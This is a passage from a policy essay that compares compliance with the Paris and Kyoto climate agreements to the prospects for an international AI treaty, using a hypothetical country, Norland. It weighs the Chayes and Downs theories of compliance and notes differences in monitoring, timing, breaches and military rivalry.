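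These are opinions about the future, and some are now out of date. The researchers finished the survey in 2020, during Trump's first term, when the American pledge was four years old. Lumkowsky told Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* that the timing partly explained the poor American ratings, and that a new survey under President Biden might produce higher ones. The second American withdrawal suggests that the pessimists were at least partly right. North American experts were the most pessimistic about their own countries, according to UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?*. Poor countries scored well on compliance, but Tsinghua University's *Editor's notes* suggests that respondents there may have been expecting foreign funding.

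The survey seems to contradict the common-sense view that ambitious promises are harder to keep. Tørstad and Wiborg cite it as evidence for that view, although Victor and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. The survey's finding and the common-sense view could both be true. Denmark can promise more than a badly governed country and still be more likely to deliver, because its ministries and courts work, but it would find a 90% cut harder than a 70% cut. Comparing countries mostly picks up differences in their institutions, which can hide the trade-off within each country between making an ambitious pledge and keeping it.

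For an AI treaty, this supports relying on Norland's domestic institutions, at least where they can see the evidence.

It is difficult to compare how well companies and states keep their commitments. The evidence about companies consists largely of disputes over what a framework's wording required for a single model. Most climate targets include a number and a date, so it will eventually be clear whether many countries met theirs.

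### Shallow promises or honest difficulties

Political scientists argued about such results long before the Paris Agreement. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes observed that states usually obey their treaties. States negotiate and consent to treaties that suit them, officials follow rules by habit, and reconsidering every obligation every day would take too much effort. The Chayeses argued that a state that fails to comply has seldom decided to cheat. More often, the treaty's language is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or skill to comply, or the change it promised takes time. They therefore thought that punishment was mostly irrelevant, and that a treaty should clarify its rules, make states' conduct visible and help those that struggle to comply.

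George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high but doubted that it meant much. In their view, what matters is a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose Norland would emit 100 units anyway. If it promises 98, it will almost certainly comply, but the treaty will have achieved almost nothing. If it promises 60, factory owners will press it every year to break the promise, and it will comply only if it expects a penalty at least as large as the savings from breaking it. High compliance without enforcement may therefore show only that states avoided deep promises, and it gives no reason to think that they would keep deep ones without enforcement.

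The Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement's predecessor, set binding targets for its first period, from 2008 to 2012. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part met their targets, nine of them by using credits from elsewhere. But the collapse of Soviet industry in the 1990s had already cut emissions in Russia and its neighbours far below their limits. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada, which was going to miss its target by a wide margin, withdrew before the period ended and so avoided the penalty, which was to make up the shortfall later with 30% added.

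The argument made by Downs and his co-authors also explains most of what the Paris plans contain. Governments could choose their own promises, and they chose ones close to their existing policies, much as players in the Singapore experiment did. Climate Action Tracker finds a small gap between promises and policies, while UNEP finds a huge one between the promises and the goal. If lack of capacity were the main problem, one would expect sensible promises that weak governments failed to carry out.

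The missed deadlines fit the Chayeses' theory less well. Filing a plan is about the least demanding duty in the Agreement, and 93% of the parties missed the deadline. The Chayeses would blame a lack of capacity, and for some governments they would be right. In a survey by the UN climate secretariat that Tørstad and Wiborg cite, officials named money and administrative capacity as the main obstacles to stronger plans. But Scoop's *COP30*, a statement from a network of campaign groups, lists the European Union, China, India and Saudi Arabia among those who had not filed by the end of September 2025, and all four had enough officials to prepare a plan. The EU was late because its member states could not agree on a target, so for large parties the delay was mostly about what to pledge.

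Financial help has also had mixed results. According to C2ES's *Paris Agreement Progress* (2025), an international fund had secured money for every developing country's first two transparency reports. Most of the poorest and smallest states still had not filed the first report by July 2026. This doesn't refute the Chayeses' argument, because a grant cannot immediately create a statistics office and these states were not obliged to hurry.

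The Chayeses' point about ambiguity needs adapting, because they had in mind treaty language that honest governments read differently. Under the Paris Agreement, and under a hybrid AI treaty, each government writes the ambiguous language itself. Clearer rules would help only if the parties agreed to them, and at Antalya they declined to do so.

Their remedies are therefore worth having for reports and deadlines, where many failures are administrative, but they would do little about Norland's decision to promise almost nothing. The fines in the Singapore experiment and Canada's exit from Kyoto both suggest that enforcement alone wouldn't fix that either.

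### Where climate is a poor guide to AI

Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions without its help, using fuel sales, trade figures and satellites, so Climate Action Tracker need not rely on a government's claims about the effect of its policies. Air samples can also expose secret production. In 2018 scientists reported that the atmosphere contained more CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, than official figures could explain. Others traced much of the excess to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Outsiders could likewise photograph a data centre in Norland by satellite and estimate its power use, but they could not tell whether the defence laboratory had tested a model before soldiers used it. This secrecy would make an AI treaty harder to monitor than the Paris Agreement, so states would probably keep their AI promises less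 well, other things being equal.

A five-year gap between climate plans is tolerable because power stations last for decades and warming depends on emissions accumulated over a long time. An AI pledge written five years ago, however, would predate ChatGPT. Even a report filed every two years might describe models that nobody uses by the time reviewers read it. Lateness is also more dangerous in AI. A climate plan that Norland files a year late can still shape most of the decade it covers, but a promise of safeguards may be useless if it comes a year after Norland's laboratory deploys a dangerous model.

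A single breach can also matter more in AI than in climate. One country's excess emissions add a little to everyone's warming, and another country can offset them by cutting more. If one laboratory loses control of a powerful model, compliance by a hundred other states does not undo the harm. A filing rate of 86% would be a poor result for AI pledges if the states that did not file included one with a leading AI programme.

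Cheap technology has made climate pledges easier to keep. A government that wants cheap electricity often has good reason to build solar farms whether or not it cares about the Paris Agreement. Safety testing of AI models may sometimes be worth its cost even without a pledge, since customers and militaries both dislike unreliable models, but delaying a powerful model has no similarly obvious benefit.

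Military advantage is probably the most important difference between climate pledges and AI pledges. A country that cuts its emissions may pay more for steel, but it does not usually leave itself open to attack. Even so, governments protected their armed forces in the climate talks. At Kyoto in 1997, American negotiators secured a rule that kept emissions from multinational military operations out of national totals. If governments wanted an exemption for military emissions, they will want a much wider one for AI models that can find weaknesses in an enemy's computers.

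Military rivalry also gives states a reason to leave a treaty when a major power does. Other governments stayed in the Paris Agreement after the American withdrawal partly because they still benefited from cleaner air and cheaper power. If Norland's main rival left an AI treaty and began training models without limits, Norland's generals would argue that staying in had become dangerous.
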